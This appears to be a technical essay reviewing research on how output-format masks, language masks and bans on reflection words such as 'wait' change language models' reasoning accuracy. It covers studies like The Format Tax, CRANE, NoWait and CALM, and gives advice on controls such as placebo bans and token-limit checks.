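Dylan Castillo, in *Structured outputs can hurt the performance of LLMs* (2024), reproduced the Llama results and then tested GPT-4o-mini. On Shuffled Objects, the model scored 95.1% in ordinary text and 89.8% in JSON with an enforced schema. With three worked examples in the prompt, it scored 92.7% and 65.9%. The two conditions again asked for different formats. When Castillo obtained JSON through function calling, without the schema mask, the model scored 79.7% with no examples and 69.5% with three, so the format itself probably caused much of the drop.

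### Separating the instruction from the mask

In *The Format Tax*, Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2026) tested six open models of 3 to 32 billion parameters with a plain prompt, a prompt that requested a format, and the same format prompt with a mask. The formats were JSON, XML, Markdown and LaTeX, and the tests covered mathematics, science and logic puzzles.

On average, the format prompt lowered scores by 3.9 points and the mask lowered them by another 1.6. Of 72 combinations of model, test and format, 39 showed a statistically significant effect, and in 36 of those the effect was already there with the prompt alone. The mask raised the share of valid outputs from 55.7% to 92.2% without improving accuracy.

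Some effects were larger than the averages. On MATH-500, Qwen3-32B lost 6.8 points when writing JSON without the mask and 12.7 with it. The accuracy of GPT-5.4 nano, a small hosted model, barely changed on the same benchmark when the prompt requested XML, but it fell by 59 points when a mask enforced the XML. Under the mask, the model skipped the calculation and filled the answer field with placeholders, such as a promise to solve the problem by algebra. Its predecessor handled the same prompt and mask well, so Lee and colleagues suspect that OpenAI trained the newer model mainly on enforced JSON.

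A prompt that specifies a format is also usually longer than a plain one, and the extra length alone could lower scores. *Capacity, Not Format* (Fan, 2026) tested this with a detailed prose prompt that requested the same content as the JSON prompt, including the known values, the approach and a check of each step. On 100 of the hardest problems in the MATH collection, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 88.7% with a short prompt, 80.7% with the detailed prose prompt and 52.5% with the JSON prompt. So the longer instructions lowered the score by 8 points and the JSON lowered it by a further 28, with no parsing failures. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored about 89% in all three conditions.

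Much of Haiku's loss came from responses that hit the token limit, but GPT-4o-mini lost 28 points even with four times the limit. More capable models may lose accuracy too. Claude Opus 4.7 fell from 96.2% to 91.0% on AIME problems when it had to write JSON, a difference of seven answers out of 133.

Haiku 4.5's MATH-500 score also didn't drop in the study by Lee and colleagues. Their schema had only a reasoning field and an answer field, while Fan required many fields and used harder problems. "The model answered in JSON" is therefore about as vague a description of the test condition as "we used a repetition penalty". Naming the hosted setting doesn't describe it fully either. GPT-4o-mini scored 60% in ordinary text, 51% in OpenAI's JSON mode, 34% with Fan's long JSON prompt and 10% when the interface forced it to call a function. In the last case, it wrote only the function's arguments,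 with no reasoning before them.

### Why an answer-only mask can limit a model

There is also a sound theoretical argument that masks harm reasoning when they stop the model from writing it out. A model has a fixed number of layers, so it can do only a limited amount of step-by-step computation before it writes a token. Writing out its reasoning lets it do more, because it can read its earlier results and continue from them. If a mask allows only "yes" or "no", the model has to answer using only the computation it can do before a single token.

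Banerjee, Suresh and colleagues (2025) prove in *CRANE* that if a grammar allows only a finite set of outputs, a model restricted to it can solve only problems in a class called TC⁰, which circuits of fixed depth can solve for inputs of any length. Deciding whether a route exists between two points in a network of one-way links is believed to lie outside this class. The researchers also prove that the limit disappears when the grammar leaves room for reasoning before the answer, by constructing a model that writes out each step of a computation.

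The proof of the limit assumes a finite grammar, but most JSON schemas with a free-text reasoning field are not finite. The argument also compares a model that can reason with one that can't, so it doesn't show that masking is harmful when neither run includes reasoning.

The same paper includes that comparison. On GSM-Symbolic, which asks for a formula instead of a number, nine open models answered without reasoning first, both with a mask and without one. Seven models scored higher with the mask, one scored the same and one scored a point lower. CRANE, the method the paper proposes, lets the model reason freely and applies the mask only between special markers around a formula. Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored 38% with CRANE, compared with 29% when it answered under the mask without reasoning and 29% when it reasoned freely with no mask. Some of that gain came from producing more formulas that the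 scoring software could read, since 94% were valid with CRANE and 82% with free reasoning alone.

### Eleven open models with matched prompts

*Constrained Decoding* (Nguyen, Silva and colleagues, 2026) reports the most thorough test so far. The test used eleven open models with 1.7 to 32 billion parameters, ten to solve problems and one to extract answers. In each comparison, the masked and unmasked runs had the same prompt and the same required output format.

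They divided masks into three types. A format constraint enforces only the structure, such as a JSON object with an answer field that can contain any text. A validity constraint also excludes answers that can't be right, so GSM8K answers must be non-negative integers and Last Letter answers must have exactly four letters. A reasoning constraint restricts the text that leads up to the answer.

The researchers tested two ways of reasoning in a single response. In one, the model reasoned inside a JSON field. In the other, it reasoned in ordinary text, and the software turned on the mask only when the model was about to end its response, which made it add a short JSON answer. The table shows percent accuracy on Last Letter for six of the models.

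| Model | Reasoning in JSON, no mask | Reasoning in JSON, format and validity | Free reasoning, no mask | Free reasoning, format only | Free reasoning, format and validity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 0 | 2.0 | 53.6 | 53.6 | 71.0 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0 | 43.8 | 42.5 | 42.6 | 56.6 |
| Qwen3-8B | 75.6 | 79.6 | 72.0 | 72.0 | 76.4 |
| Qwen3.5-2B | 60.9 | 69.1 | 50.1 | 63.0 | 75.5 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 23.1 | 88.9 | 87.6 | 87.6 | 92.8 |
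| Qwen3.5-27B | 90.4 | 93.3 | 93.9 | 94.7 | 95.7 |

No mask in the table lowered a score, but where the model reasons can matter far more than the mask. With both constraints on, Llama-3-8B scored 2% when it reasoned inside JSON and 71% when it reasoned freely. The prompt can matter just as much. Kurt got 77% from Llama-3-8B with reasoning inside masked JSON, probably mainly because his prompt had a worked example and the prompt behind the 2% score had none.

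With free reasoning, the format constraint alone changed accuracy by 1.2 points or less for nine of the ten models. The validity constraint added 1.0 to 17.4 points, and 2.1 to 13.2 points on a harder version with eight names.

These gains help a developer who needs a usable answer, but only some of them correct actual mistakes. In one example, the model listed the letters o, y, a and a, then wrote "oya", and the mask led it to the correct "oyaa". In others, the mask turned "h e n e" into "hene" or 28.00 into 28, but a more flexible scorer would have accepted the original answers. The validity constraint also gives the software the length of the answer. An unmasked run with that length in the prompt might be a fairer comparison, but the study doesn't include one.

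Strict scoring explains the most extreme results. Gemma-2-9B scored 0% on GSM8K when it had to write JSON without a mask and 86.7% with one. It could do the arithmetic without a mask, since it scored 82.9% when it reasoned freely. But only 0.2% of its unmasked JSON responses passed the parser, which rejected even correct JSON if it was inside Markdown code fences.

For the reasoning constraint, Nguyen and colleagues forced responses to begin with "Let's think step by step". On GSM8K, this changed accuracy by −0.3 to +2.5 points. On AIME 2026, three models gained 1.1 to 2.4 points and Qwen3.5-4B lost 6.6. Standard deviations across runs were mostly 2 to 6 points, so the AIME results are too noisy to show whether the phrase helps.

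### Why a mask on the answer can't hurt, and when it can

Nguyen and colleagues also prove that, under certain conditions, a mask on the answer can't make the correct answer less likely. Suppose the model has read a prompt x and written its reasoning R, and the correct answer consists of the tokens s_1 to s_T. Without a mask, the probability of that answer is

P(answer) = p(s_1 | x, R) · p(s_2 | x, R, s_1) · … · p(s_T | x, R, s_1, …, s_{T−1})

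At each step t, the mask gives the forbidden tokens zero probability and divides the others by Z_t, the total probability that the model had given to the allowed tokens. If the mask allows the correct answer, all of its tokens survive, and each of their probabilities is divided by the Z_t for that step:

P_mask(answer) = P(answer) / (Z_1 · Z_2 · … · Z_T)

Every Z_t is at most 1, so dividing by their product can't lower the probability. The two probabilities are equal if the mask removes nothing the model might have written along the way.

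Suppose the correct answer has a probability of 0.6. At the first step, the model assigns 0.1 to a forbidden code marker, so Z_1 is 0.9. At the last step, it assigns 0.2 to a forbidden extra letter, so Z is 0.8. If the mask removes nothing at other steps, the probability of the correct answer rises to 0.6 / (0.9 × 0.8), or about 0.83.

The result also holds for greedy decoding, because a token that ranked first still ranks first after the mask removes other tokens. It can fail under top-p sampling if the software applies the mask before the cutoff. Suppose a wrong token has a probability of 0.88, the right one 0.06 and a forbidden one 0.05. With p at 0.9, the right token is among the candidates. Once the mask removes the forbidden token, the wrong one rises to about 0.93, which passes the cutoff by itself, so the right token is no longer a candidate.

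A more common problem is that the mask forbids the wording of a correct answer. Suppose the model gives a probability of 0.6 to "1/2", 0.1 to "0.5" and 0.3 to the wrong answer "0.6". Without a mask, it is right 70% of the time. A mask that allows only decimals leaves "0.5" and "0.6", and the model is right 25% of the time.

Nguyen and colleagues show a milder version of this with film reviews. The prompt told four Qwen models to classify each review as "Positive" or "Negative", but a mask allowed only substitutes such as "Good" or "Disappointing". Accuracy fell by 5.6 to 9.2 points. When the mask allowed only the two original labels, accuracy stayed within 0.2 points of the unmasked score.

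The proof also requires the reasoning to be the same in both runs. One of the study's experiments met this condition by having a second model extract the answer, with and without a mask, from reasoning that was already complete. Across nine models on GSM8K, the mask raised accuracy by 0.6 to 3.1 points.

The condition doesn't hold when the model reasons inside the JSON that the mask controls, because the mask can then change the reasoning. The additional 1.6-point loss in *The Format Tax* therefore doesn't contradict the proof. Lee and colleagues also used a different scoring rule that accepted a correct answer even if the format was broken, so a mask couldn't raise the score just by fixing the format.

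### Masks on the reasoning itself

We can't predict from theory whether accuracy will rise or fall when a mask acts on the reasoning, because the mask may remove good lines of reasoning, bad ones or both. Experiments that force a model to reason in one language are a good test because the prompt can stay the same.

QwQ-32B-Preview, an earlier release of QwQ-32B, often mixes languages. When it solved MATH-500 problems in Chinese, 77.4% of its responses switched between Chinese and English at least once, and it averaged about seven switches per problem. It sometimes switched for a technical term and sometimes for an English phrase that began a check of its work.

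Li, Xin and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Language Mixing on Bilingual LLM Reasoning*, masked the tokens of the other language so that the model had to reason entirely in Chinese. Accuracy on MATH-500 fell by 5.6 points (28 of 500 problems; paired t-test, p = 0.0017). Less than 5% of the tokens in the unmasked responses were in a language other than Chinese, so the loss came from blocking a small part of the text.

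The same kind of mask improved accuracy on Gaokao Cloze, a set of fill-in-the-blank problems from the Chinese college entrance exam. Li and colleagues think the model is better at these problems in Chinese, because it probably saw most of them in Chinese during training, but habitually switches to English. If they had run only one of the two tests, they could have concluded that the mask damages reasoning or that it improves it, depending on which test they ran.

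*Language Mixing in Reasoning Language Models* (Wang, Lange and colleagues, 2025) masked tokens by writing system instead of by language, and lifted the mask before the final answer. It tested three open models of 14 to 70 billion parameters on logic puzzles in six languages. On the Hindi puzzles, forcing the models to reason in the Latin alphabet raised accuracy by 44% to 115% relative to unmasked reasoning. Forcing them to reason in Hindi script gave the lowest accuracy of any option.

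A careless mask on English may also block algebra, because English words, variable names and LaTeX commands use the same letters. Format masks don't have this problem. An evaluator should read a few solutions generated under the language mask before trusting the score.

### A two-by-two test

An evaluator can separate the effects of the instruction and the mask by varying them independently. The table shows this design with the average accuracies Lee and colleagues found for their six open models.

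| | No mask | Mask |
|---|---|---|
| No format instruction | 61.5% | Not tested |
| Format instruction | 57.3% | 55.7% |

Here, asking for the format lowers the score by 4.2 points (down the left-hand column), and enforcing it lowers the score by 1.6 points (across the bottom row). The bottom row matters most to a developer who can't do without the format, because the mask is the only thing they can still switch off.

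Lee and colleagues left the fourth cell empty because a mask without a format instruction produced incoherent text. The 2024 JSON-mode prompt came close to testing this condition, since it never mentioned JSON. A small run is enough for a strict format, to see what happens if someone deploys the mask with the wrong prompt. A language mask should get a full run, because a model may reason well in Chinese without being told to.

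All four cells should use the same questions, worked examples and decoding settings. Any repetition penalty should be off, because it can break JSON even without a mask. The reasoning should come before the answer in every cell, and the evaluator should confirm this in the outputs. An extra run in which the model reasons in ordinary text and formats the answer afterwards would also be useful. In *The Format Tax*, this two-step approach significantly improved accuracy in 42 of 72 combinations and worsened it in two. If the extra run recovers the lost accuracy, the model was able to solve the problems, and the loss came from reasoning and formatting at the same time.

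Parsing failures should be counted separately from wrong answers. Each response falls into one of four groups: correct and parsed by the software, correct but not parsed, wrong, or missing a final answer (including responses that hit the token limit). The share of responses in the first group is the accuracy a product would deliver. Including the second group gives a better measure of what the model can do.

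The choice of scorer can change the result more than the mask does. Kurt scored the same saved Last Letter responses in three ways and got 35% with a strict text pattern, 57% with a second language model and 61% with a more flexible pattern. In *The Format Tax*, the average loss from formatting on MATH-500 was 10.1 points with an automatic scorer. That scorer rejected answers such as "10%" where the key had "10", and it did so more often in formatted responses than in plain ones. When a language model judged mathematical equivalence instead, the measured loss was 6.6 points.

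Counting parsing failures separately also helps interpret older results. On GSM8K, Tam and colleagues found that Claude 3 Haiku's accuracy fell from 86.5% in ordinary text to 23.4% when the prompt specified a JSON schema. The software couldn't parse 60% of those JSON responses, nearly enough to account for the whole drop. When the prompt asked for JSON without a schema, the model scored 87.0%.

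## Add controls when words are banned from the reasoning

If the prompt and the output format stay the same, a change in accuracy must come from the logit rule or from chance, but the rule's effect can still have more than one explanation. If accuracy falls after a researcher bans "wait" from a model's reasoning traces, the model may have needed the word to check its work, or it may write worse whenever it can't use a common word. If accuracy rises, the ban may have improved the reasoning, or it may only have shortened traces that would otherwise have hit the token limit.

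Bans on reflection words are the best case for learning to tell these explanations apart, because several teams have tried them on the same models. Most teams wanted to shorten the traces to save tokens.

Counting reflection words doesn't show whether they help. *Stop Unnecessary Reflection*, a 2026 paper, found that in two small models trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs, accuracy on AIME fell as responses contained more reflection words. But hard problems tend to produce both more reflection words and more wrong answers, so this pattern could appear even if every "wait" helped. Running the same problems with and without a ban keeps problem difficulty equal across the two conditions.

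### NoWait

Wang, Feng and colleagues (2025) introduced the best-known ban, NoWait, in *Wait, We Don't Need to "Wait"! Removing Thinking Tokens Improves Reasoning Efficiency*. To build the word list, they ran QwQ-32B 32 times on AIME 2025, split the traces at blank lines and picked the most frequent words. They report 15 words, but their printed list has 17. Most, such as "hmm", "maybe", "verify" and "alternatively", plausibly signal doubt, a check or a new approach. The list also contains "but", "any", "other", "another", "again" and "now", which have many other uses in ordinary English.

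For each model they tested, Wang and colleagues then searched the vocabulary for every token that contains a listed word. This catches variants such as "WAIT", but also unrelated words such as "know" (which contains "now"), "many" ("any"), "against" ("again") and "distribution" ("but"). They removed unreasonable matches by hand, such as "Ohio" (which contains "oh"). Anyone who repeats the method should publish the final token list, because also banning words like "know" and "many" would change the experiment.

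At each step, the software sets the logits of the banned tokens to a large negative number. In one trace, QvQ-72B-Preview, a model that also reads images and video, got around the ban by switching languages. It wrote the Chinese for "any" and "another" in the middle of English sentences, and the Spanish "otros" for "other". It reached the same answer with the ban as without it, but used 445 tokens instead of 2,119.

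The main results cover three models. Wang and colleagues ran each test five times with a limit of 32,768 tokens and scored unfinished runs as wrong.

| Model and test | Accuracy, no ban | Accuracy, NoWait | Tokens, no ban | Tokens, NoWait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| QwQ-32B, AMC 2023 | 91.3% | 95.5% | 7,542 | 5,267 |
| QwQ-32B, AIME 2024 | 73.3% | 71.3% | 14,142 | 11,907 |
| QwQ-32B, AIME 2025 | 66.7% | 68.0% | 15,240 | 10,548 |
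| Phi-4-reasoning-plus, AMC 2023 | 90.0% | 96.0% | 6,366 | 4,524 |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus, AIME 2024 | 70.0% | 69.3% | 15,161 | 11,185 |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus, AIME 2025 | 59.3% | 62.7% | 16,257 | 12,490 |
| Qwen3-32B, AMC 2023 | 97.5% | 96.7% | 6,424 | 5,560 |
| Qwen3-32B, AIME 2024 | 81.3% | 83.3% | 12,720 | 10,732 |
| Qwen3-32B, AIME 2025 | 66.7% | 64.4% | 14,987 | 12,930 |

The traces became 13% to 31% shorter, and accuracy rose in some cases and fell in others. Wang and colleagues concluded that advanced reasoning doesn't require explicit self-reflection.

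### Larger losses on other models and tests

The conclusion looks weaker outside this table. With the ban, Kimi-VL-A3B-Thinking, another model that reads images, lost 1.8 to 2.5 points on three visual benchmarks and 7.25 points on EMMA-mini, where questions require reasoning over text and images together. Its EMMA-mini score fell from 34.75% to 27.5%, a drop of about a fifth. Wang and colleagues describe the average loss of 3.4 points across the four benchmarks as modest.

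They also tested smaller models that had learned to reason by distillation, which means training on a stronger model's outputs. The next table shows the change in accuracy under NoWait, in points. For comparison, it includes Qwen3-32B, which learned through reinforcement learning (training with rewards for correct answers).

| Model | AMC 2023 | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
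| Qwen3-32B | −0.8 | +2.0 | −2.2 | −6.1 |
| Qwen3-14B | −0.8 | −5.3 | −16.7 | −4.8 |
| Qwen3-8B | −3.0 | −4.7 | −14.6 | −5.4 |
| Qwen3-4B | +1.8 | −4.7 | −13.3 | +22.7 |
| Llama-Nemotron-Nano-8B | +0.5 | −8.7 | −11.3 | −11.3 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | −1.0 | −8.0 | −8.7 | −8.2 |

(The 22.7-point gain is probably a misprint, because it would put the 4-billion-parameter model well ahead of the 32-billion one.)

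An evaluator who tested only on AMC would have approved the ban for nearly all of these models. Wang and colleagues attribute the pattern to difficulty, with AIME 2025 as the hardest of the three competitions, but their baselines don't fit that explanation very well. Without the ban, Qwen3-14B scored 78.7% on AIME 2024 and 78.0% on AIME 2025, and Qwen3-4B scored 70.0% on both. The two exams were about equally hard for these models, yet the losses on AIME 2025 were roughly three times as large as on AIME 2024.

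Their other explanation is that distilled models depend more on reflection words than models trained by reinforcement learning. But the distilled Qwen3 models are also the smaller ones, so the comparison can't separate training method from size. Phi-4-reasoning-plus, which has 14 billion parameters and whose training included reinforcement learning, gained 3.3 points on AIME 2025, while Qwen3-14B lost 16.7. This suggests that size alone isn't the cause, but the two models differ in many other ways.

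### Placebo bans

These results don't show whether the reflection words themselves matter, since banning 17 other common words might have done similar damage. Yu, Nakanishi and Cheng (2026), at Kyoto University, tested this with placebo bans in *Revisiting Anthropomorphic Reflection Markers in Large Language Model Reasoning*.

They tested R1-Distill-Qwen at 1.5 and 7 billion parameters on BIG-Bench Hard (6,510 questions on varied reasoning tasks), MMLU-Pro (12,032 multiple-choice questions, a harder version of MMLU), AIME 2024 and GSM8K. Their list of banned words has 35 entries, a few of them repeats, and shares only six words with NoWait's. It allows "but", "check" and "verify", and bans "I", "we", "let" and "assume", which are ordinary words in a mathematical solution. If a listed word takes several tokens, the software blocks only the last token, so the model can start writing "Alternatively"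 but can't finish it.

One placebo banned 35 unrelated words. Another banned unrelated words chosen to match the frequency of the reflection words, with a new list for each model and benchmark. The table gives the 7-billion-parameter model's single-attempt accuracy (pass@1) in percent.

| Test | No ban | Reflection words | Random words | Equally frequent words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BIG-Bench Hard | 63.7 | 66.0 | 61.5 | 64.9 |
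| MMLU-Pro | 38.7 | 41.5 | 39.0 | 39.4 |
| AIME 2024 | 21.6 | 23.4 | 20.1 | 20.5 |
| GSM8K | 91.2 | 89.5 | 88.8 | 88.4 |

On BIG-Bench Hard, banning reflection words raised accuracy by 2.3 points and banning random words lowered it by 2.2, so the gain depends at least partly on which 35 words are banned. Banning words as frequent as the reflection words is a stricter comparison. That raised accuracy by 1.2 points, so about half of the gain might have come from banning any words of that frequency.

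The placebos change the interpretation of the GSM8K result even more. They lowered the score by 2.4 and 2.8 points, while the reflection ban lowered it by 1.7, so the drop is not evidence that the model needs its reflection words to do arithmetic. A clearer example is the smaller model's AIME score, which fell from 15.1% to 10.1% with the reflection ban and to 10.0% with the ban on equally frequent words. Almost all of that loss could come from banning common words in general.

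A developer deciding whether to ship a ban should compare it with no ban, because users will experience the full loss whatever its cause. The placebo comparison is useful for finding out what the banned words themselves do.

Some of these placebo words are common in school arithmetic problems. The random list includes "first", "second", "total", "value", "left" and "result", and one of the frequency-matched lists for GSM8K includes "total", "each", "less" and "many". If banning them does extra harm, the reflection ban will look less harmful by comparison. Placebo words should be as dispensable as possible for the task and should appear in similar positions to the reflection words. Reflection words mostly open sentences, where a writer has more alternatives than in the middle of a sentence, where "total" tends to appear.

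It also helps to draw several placebo lists and report the spread of their scores, since any single list can happen to lower scores unusually far. The evaluator can check how well the placebo lists match the real one by counting how often each ban changes the chosen token, because lists that are equally frequent in normal output may still change it a very different number of times.

### Asking the model to avoid the words

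Yu and colleagues also tried a prompt that listed the words and told the model not to use them. This is a different kind of intervention from a ban, because the prompt also asked for formal, objective language, which changed the style of the whole response. It also didn't reliably remove the words. On MMLU-Pro, "wait" became more common in some responses than without the instruction. A study of any ban should report how often the banned words still appear.

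The prompt raised the smaller model's pass@1 on BIG-Bench Hard from 28.0% to 33.1% but lowered the larger model's pass@1 on MMLU-Pro from 38.7% to 32.7%. The gains looked bigger with more attempts. The table gives pass@1 followed by pass@16, in percent.

| Model and test | No ban | Prompt ban | Token ban |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B, BIG-Bench Hard | 28.0 / 64.5 | 33.1 / 81.3 | 28.5 / 64.2 |
| 1.5B, MMLU-Pro | 7.7 / 37.8 | 9.4 / 43.4 | 8.9 / 38.8 |
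| 1.5B, AIME 2024 | 15.1 / 35.3 | 6.7 / 40.0 | 10.1 / 36.3 |
| 1.5B, GSM8K | 78.6 / 95.9 | 78.2 / 96.0 | 75.6 / 95.1 |
| 7B, BIG-Bench Hard | 63.7 / 90.9 | 61.6 / 91.1 | 66.0 / 91.5 |
| 7B, MMLU-Pro | 38.7 / 70.1 | 32.7 / 70.2 | 41.5 / 72.0 |
| 7B, AIME 2024 | 21.6 / 48.1 | 23.3 / 46.7 | 23.4 / 58.8 |
| 7B, GSM8K | 91.2 / 97.3 | 87.7 / 98.0 | 89.5 / 98.3 |

Yu and colleagues argue that if the banned words were necessary, correct solutions should become harder to find even with many attempts, and they mostly didn't. The 7-billion-parameter model's pass@16 on AIME rose by more than ten points under the token ban. This is reasonable evidence that the model can still solve the problems, but weak evidence of how well it would work in a product that shows users one answer, because pass@16 can rise when the attempts become more varied, even if the typical attempt gets worse. On GSM8K, the same ban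 raised pass@16 by one point and lowered pass@1 by 1.7 points.

Pass@16 is also a poor measure on multiple-choice tests. Most MMLU-Pro questions have ten options, so 16 random guesses would include the right one about 81% of the time, which is higher than any MMLU-Pro score in the table.

### Checking without the banned words

Bans do less harm than expected partly because models keep checking their work using different words. Yu and colleagues had GPT-5.4 mini sort responses by whether the tested model checked its reasoning before reaching an answer, after reaching one, or not at all. Under the token ban, the larger model kept checking on most benchmarks, and on GSM8K almost all the responses that had contained a check still did. In one response, the model found a contradiction, wrote that it must have misunderstood, and reread the problem. The prompt ban, by contrast, removed many of the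 checks on GSM8K.

*Internal states before wait modulate reasoning patterns* (Troitskii, Pal and colleagues, 2025) suggests a reason. The researchers examined R1-Distill-Llama-8B just before it wrote "wait" and picked out 100 internal features that most raised or lowered the word's probability. Strengthening some of these features made the model start over, express doubt or double-check. The tendency to check therefore seems to exist before the model writes the word, and a logit rule doesn't change the computation behind that tendency. The researchers steered all 100 features on a single problem and four of them on 100 MATH-500 problems, where a judge model's ratings showed the expected behavior much more clearly for some features than for others. They didn't test a word ban, so this explanation is plausible but not demonstrated.

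An evaluator can measure how selective a ban is by counting the tokens in reflective steps and other steps separately. *ReflCtrl* (2025) did this on GSM8K for a method that steers activations. Tokens in reflective steps fell by 75% to 85%, but tokens in other steps also fell by 34% to 44%. The paper identified reflective steps by keywords. A word ban would remove those keywords, so a human reader or a judge model would have to identify the steps instead.

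### How a token limit can favor a ban

Yu and colleagues stopped every run at 4,096 tokens, which is very short for these models and an eighth of the limit in the NoWait study. In *Efficient Reasoning Through Suppression of Self-Affirmation Reflections in Large Reasoning Models*, Liu, Shen and colleagues (2025) ran the same 7-billion-parameter model on AIME 2024 with a limit of about 32,000 tokens. The model averaged 13,782 tokens and scored 50.8%, compared with 21.6% in the Kyoto study.

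A tight token limit favors any intervention that shortens the trace. Suppose a model attempts 1,000 problems. Without a ban, 300 runs hit the limit and count as wrong, and 80% of the 700 finished runs are right, so the score is 56%. With a ban, only 150 runs hit the limit, and 75% of the 850 finished runs are right. The score rises to about 64%, even though accuracy among finished runs fell.

That fall doesn't prove harm either, because the 150 runs that now finish are probably on harder problems. If the model gets half of them right and does as well as before on the other 700, accuracy among finished runs will still drop to about 75%. So a study needs to report the overall score, the cut-off rate and the accuracy among finished runs. It can also compare the two conditions on only the questions the model finished in both.

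The most direct test is to repeat the comparison at several limits, for example 4,000, 8,000, 16,000 and 32,000 tokens. If the ban's advantage shrinks as the limit rises, much of it came from avoiding the cut-off. This doesn't require four sets of runs. An evaluator can generate once at the highest limit, cut the saved traces at each lower one, and score them again. (This fails if the software forces the model to answer when it reaches the limit, because the forced answer has to be generated separately.)

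The Kyoto results show signs of this problem. The smaller model scored 7.7% on MMLU-Pro without a ban, which is worse than guessing, so many of its responses probably contained no answer that the software could score. The limit should matter least on GSM8K, where the two models averaged only about 700 and 1,500 tokens in tests by Liu and colleagues. The token ban lowered pass@1 for both models only on GSM8K, and raised it for both on BIG-Bench Hard and MMLU-Pro. The limit can't explain the smaller model's loss on AIME.

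A placebo ban doesn't control for trace length, because there is no obvious reason why banning "total" or "near" would shorten a trace. Part of the reflection ban's advantage over the placebos could therefore come from the model finishing more often.

Token limits can also differ within a study. Wang and colleagues compared NoWait with a prompt that tells the model to skip its reasoning, but they gave the prompted model a lower limit of 10,000 tokens and then forced an answer. On AIME 2025, QwQ-32B scored 40% with the prompt, using an average of 8,167 tokens, and 68% with NoWait. The lower limit may explain some of that gap.

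### Banning "wait" only when the model is unsure

A reflection word such as "wait" can start a useful correction or a pointless repetition, and banning it from the whole trace removes both. *Oops, Wait* (2026) tracked how likely the model was to give its answer at each point in a trace, and found that this probability often jumps. A "wait" before the jump usually extends or reconsiders the reasoning, while one after it usually begins a double-check or a summary.

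Liu and colleagues tried to remove only redundant checks, in which the model confirms something it has already worked out correctly. They had a larger model label these checks in 500 solutions, and its labels were right about 81% of the time on a small hand-labeled set. "Wait" tended to have a lower probability at the start of these checks than at the start of other reflections, so their rule bans the word only when its probability is below a threshold, such as 0.9.

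The tests covered thresholds from 0.1 to 0.9 on five models and four mathematics benchmarks. At 0.3, traces became 1% to 7% shorter, and average accuracy changed by −0.2 to +1.5 points. At 0.9, traces became 8% to 19% shorter, and average accuracy fell by 0.6 to 1.1 points across all five models. Losses on AIME 2024 were larger than the averages, which include the easy GSM8K, where scores barely moved.

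| Model | AIME 2024, no ban | AIME 2024, threshold 0.9 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 31.7% | 28.3% | −3.4 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 50.8% | 47.1% | −3.7 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 70.4% | 66.3% | −4.1 |
| QwQ-32B | 78.3% | 76.7% | −1.6 |
| Qwen3-32B | 80.4% | 78.8% | −1.6 |

The last three models are about the same size, so comparing them is a fairer test of whether distilled models are more vulnerable. The distilled one lost more than the two trained by reinforcement learning, as Wang and colleagues would predict, but the gap is only 2.5 points on a 30-problem exam, which is too small to settle the question. Size made no visible difference among the three distilled models.

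Banning more words saved more tokens but eventually reduced accuracy further. For the 1.5-billion-parameter model at a threshold of 0.9, banning "wait", "alternatively" and "but" together shortened the average trace by 44%. Its AIME score fell to 24.6%, about seven points below its score with no ban.

### CALM: waiting until the answer settles

*CALM* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses the model's own answers to decide when to start the ban. At the end of each reasoning step, the software prompts the model for a trial answer on a separate branch, so the prompt doesn't affect the main trace. After four matching answers in a row, and no earlier than the tenth step, it bans "wait", "alternatively" and "hmm" for the rest of the reasoning. A softer version lowers the words' logits by an amount that grows with each use, up to 10.

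A pilot experiment shows why they didn't stop the model at that point. On the competition problems in OlympiadBench, R1-Distill-Qwen-7B gave four matching answers on 633 of 675 questions. Those answers were right 46.0% of the time, but when the model continued, its final answers were right 56.4% of the time, so four matching answers don't reliably show that the model has finished reasoning. Banning the three words from then on cut the remaining tokens by about a fifth and kept accuracy close to 56.4%, which suggests that the useful later reasoning didn't depend much on those words.

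Across five benchmarks, the full ban cut tokens by 19% to 25% on four distilled models, and average accuracy rose by 0.07 to 1.48 points. The average is misleading for R1-Distill-Llama-8B, which gained 0.25 points overall only because its GPQA score rose from 16.5% to 25.3%. GPQA questions have four options, so guessing would score about 25%, and the 16.5% probably reflects missing or unreadable answers. The model's average over the other four benchmarks fell by almost two points, with a 5.8-point drop on AMC.

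The same study tested words one at a time on MATH-500 with R1-Distill-Qwen-7B. Banning "so" or "therefore" after the answers matched didn't shorten the traces, which makes these words useful controls for trace length. Banning "wait" alone cut the average trace from 3,847 tokens to 3,042. Banning eight words together, including "but", "so" and "therefore", led to lower accuracy (90.1% versus 92.3%) and longer traces than banning the three reflection words.

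### Why the studies disagree

All four teams tested R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, so their results on that model are the easiest to compare. The arrows go from accuracy without the ban to accuracy with it.

| Study | Ban | Token limit | AIME | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | 17 words and tokens that contain them, throughout | 32,768 | 34.7% → 26.7% (2024), 40.0% → 31.3% (2025) | 49.1% → 40.9% |
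| Yu and colleagues | 35 entries, throughout | 4,096 | 21.6% → 23.4% (2024) | Not tested |
| Liu, Shen and colleagues | "wait" when its probability is below 0.9 | About 32,000 | 50.8% → 47.1% (2024) | 50.9% → 51.0% |
| Liu, Li and colleagues | Three words, after four matching answers | 32,768 | 36.7% → 42.2% (2025) | 47.1% → 48.5% |

The clearest conflict is between NoWait and CALM. On AIME 2025 and GPQA, with the same token limit, NoWait lowered this model's score by more than eight points on each test, while CALM did not lower either score. The length of the word list is a likely reason, since banning only "wait" left the GPQA score unchanged. Similarly, Qwen3-32B lost six points on GPQA under NoWait but gained 0.3 when Liu, Shen and colleagues banned only low-probability uses of "wait". *When Is Thinking Enough?* (2026), which proposes a competing method, also argues that banning every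 reflection word can disrupt reasoning. Timing could also matter, since CALM leaves the early reasoning alone, but no result in the table separates the effect of timing from that of the number of banned words.

The Kyoto study banned the most words and still found a gain on AIME. Its low token limit is the most obvious explanation, although the study also didn't ban "but", "check" or "verify".

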